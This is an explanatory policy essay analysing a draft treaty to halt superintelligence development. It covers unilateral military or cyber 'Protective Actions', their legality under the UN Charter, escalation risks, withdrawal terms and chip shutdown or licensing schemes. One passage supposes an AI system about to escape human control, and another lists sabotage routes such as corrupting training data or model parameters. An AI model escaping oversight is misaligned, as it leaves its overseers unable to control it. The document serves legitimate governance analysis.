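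### What one government may do by itself

Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" without a finding by the Council if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. That member judges the evidence itself. It may sabotage the work through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy them by military force.

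Force is a last resort, so the acting government should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. But it may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Since a cluster of this size could reach the training limit in a little over a day, a government could describe almost any suspected training run as time-sensitive.

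A refused inspection does not by itself justify force. Article XII lists the articles whose violation can, and Article X, on inspections, is not among them. The US government would need evidence of work aimed at superintelligence. Article II presumes that aim for unauthorised development beyond the training limits, so evidence of a large run would probably suffice. Evidence of undeclared chips might not, because the presumption covers training, not possession of hardware. In practice, a government that was sure the building held a data centre might use force before learning what the chips were doing.

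To prevent abuse, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a regime. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and when it will end. The Council then reviews what happened. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding against itself, just as a suspected state could.

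Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. This promise would be hard to keep. If China bombed an American data centre, Britain would have to choose between Article XII and its NATO commitment to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on itself. The US government would say that the strike had not met the conditions, and a deadlocked Council could not settle the question.

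When the Council cannot act against one of its two founding members, the design relies on the other's willingness to use force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but in a dispute between the founding members a ruling would usually be impossible, so waiting for one would make no sense.

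### Is such a strike lawful?

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article XII relies on the self-defence exception, citing Article 51 of the Charter, and adds that the speed of the threat may make pre-emptive action necessary.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers think a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, while others read the text strictly. There is much less support for using force to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous capability when no attack is expected. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

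Members of the agreement would declare in advance that the development of superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them. If a system were about to escape human control, a government could reasonably argue that it would be too late to act after an attack. The argument is much weaker for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Developers had already trained many models that large by 2025, so it would be hard to present another as an imminent threat to a foreign country.

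Consent given by joining the agreement is also a doubtful legal basis for Protective Actions against China. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, and a state probably cannot agree in advance to an attack it opposes when it comes. Article XII of the agreement also allows force against states that have not joined and so have not consented.

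### Attacking a nuclear power

Scher and colleagues give several precedents for using force against weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States did the same nine days later. The closest parallel to a refused inspection is Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with UN weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what a government would risk doing to China or the United States.

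*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a government that fired missiles at a data centre to uphold deterrence would risk nuclear escalation. Striking a data centre on a military base would be especially dangerous, because officers who saw the missiles approaching would have minutes to decide whether they carried nuclear warheads and whether more would follow.

Sabotage would be less dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power expects its rivals to disable any project that aims at superintelligence. Rivals could corrupt the training data or the model's parameters, or interfere with cooling and power, before turning to missiles. The standoff depends on each government knowing that its rivals are ready to do this, so that none mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. The paper also recommends building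 data centres in remote places, where an attack would harm fewer people.

An attack may come after training has finished. Destroying the chips would not then destroy the model if a copy exists elsewhere, and Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a cluster of only a few. An attack at that point might slow further training, but it would not return the situation to what it was before the model was trained.

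Barnett thinks some leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, which would weaken deterrence, but that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the halt. The same worry could make war more likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to attack before a rival gains a decisive advantage. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) discusses a RAND paper on the same question and concludes that the AI race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The agreement depends on leaders who hold that belief, since others would have little reason to sign.

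A war would probably also end the agreement. Barnett expects that fighting between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible and could push both countries to build more advanced systems to gain an advantage. An attack meant to stop a training run could therefore result in many more training runs.

Governments have not worked out how to contain such a crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how a state could show that its strikes would hit only data centres, and what emergency channels it would need. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 might help them avoid misunderstandings, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement.

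### Should a treaty state the threat openly?

Most arms-control treaties do not mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues include it in theirs because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what a violation could lead to. Including it also lets them set conditions on the use of force, such as requiring an attacker to name its targets and forbidding it to seize territory.

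Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, disagrees. Asked about preparing to bomb data centres, he told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that "certain things don't have to be said". He also calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly after a deadly AI accident. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to the threats themselves and would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of preventive war.

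The case for openness is fairly strong if states will consider force anyway. With a published rule, a defence ministry knows which activities are dangerous for it, and other governments have a standard for judging an attack. But the rule is only as predictable as the judgement of the government applying it. "Credible evidence" may mean an intercepted message that nobody else can see, and a government that wanted to destroy a rival's military computers could claim to have one.

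Drafters could reduce this risk by having a panel from countries outside the dispute examine the evidence, within perhaps 48 hours, before anyone used force. The panel could not stop a superpower, but an attacker that ignored it would find it harder to claim the protection of Article XII. The accuser would have to trust the panel with its intelligence sources, and even 48 hours might be too long.

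### Leaving the agreement

China could also withdraw. Article XV allows this if "extraordinary events" have put a country's supreme interests at risk. This wording is standard in arms-control treaties and lets each government judge for itself whether the condition is met. The notice period is 12 months, as in the Outer Space Treaty, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The other conditions are much stricter than usual. During the notice period, the departing state must help the agency certify that it won't be able to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for these terms. After leaving, the state can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

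If a state withdrew lawfully, its defence ministry would lose every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including machines that had never trained an AI model. The United States would have to give up or disable its nuclear-weapons supercomputer, El Capitan. A government that wanted to train larger models would gain nothing by following these rules, because it would lose the chips before it was free to use them. It would do better to keep the chips and leave without notice, or to stay in and refuse inspections. The exit terms may also deter governments from joining, since a later government could not withdraw lawfully without giving up or disabling its own large clusters.

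The drafters were trying to prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection, North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the notice remained. The treaty does not require a departing member to give up nuclear equipment, so North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

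Article XV would close that gap on paper, but North Korea is unlikely to have given up its reactor to comply with such a clause. The response to North Korea was also weaker than the one Article XII provides for. In 1994 the US government considered bombing the reactor but chose to negotiate, even though North Korea had not yet tested a weapon. After North Korea tested one in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that the sanctions did not stop the programme. The resolution did not authorise force, so it is a precedent for only the mildest measures in Article XII.

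A state that kept its large clusters could also break the training limit almost at once, whereas North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon more than three years after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty survived that defection, but the drafters consider even one superintelligence, built by anyone, comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.

### Could chips make withdrawal harder?

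Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers to withdrawal, which they left out of the draft to keep its deterrence methods minimal:

| Method | Who could stop the chips | Which chips | Main military objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual shutdown devices | The United States and China, each for the other's clusters | Any cluster with a device installed | A rival could use them in an ordinary war |
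| Licences from several states | States that refuse to renew their approval | New chips with built-in locks | Operations would depend on foreign approval |
| Hosting in third countries | The host, by seizing or destroying the chips | Any chips that owners move abroad | Secret data and wartime access would depend on the host |

The shutdown devices would let either government permanently disable the other's clusters without firing a missile, which is safer than the strikes in Article XII. But in a war over Taiwan, China could use them on the first day to switch off the computers that sort American intelligence. The US government could do the same in return, unless China had already cut the connection to its own devices. Each side would then have a reason to act first in a crisis. A temporary shutdown that both governments could reverse would be less dangerous, particularly after a false alarm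 or a hack.

Licences would work more slowly. If a chip needed a new licence every 60 days, its owner would have warning before it stopped, and could negotiate or prepare. Requiring approval from, say, three of five states would prevent a single rival from disabling an army's chips. But licence locks would not affect chips already in use, so the method would take years to become effective. A state with skilled engineers would also try to remove the locks. Many armed forces already rely on foreign spare parts and software for their aircraft, but they get these from allies, not from the country they expect to fight.

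Hosting would probably be least acceptable for classified work, because an intelligence agency would have to send its secrets abroad, and an enemy could cut the cables or pressure the host. Hosting would suit a company's training cluster much better, since the company has fewer secrets and could tolerate an interruption.

A ministry might accept any of these methods for large commercial clusters before it accepted them for its own. Governments could accommodate this without a military exemption by applying the method only to clusters above a certain size, such as 100,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan would then not be covered, but a state that left the agreement with a similar machine could still exceed the training limit within hours.
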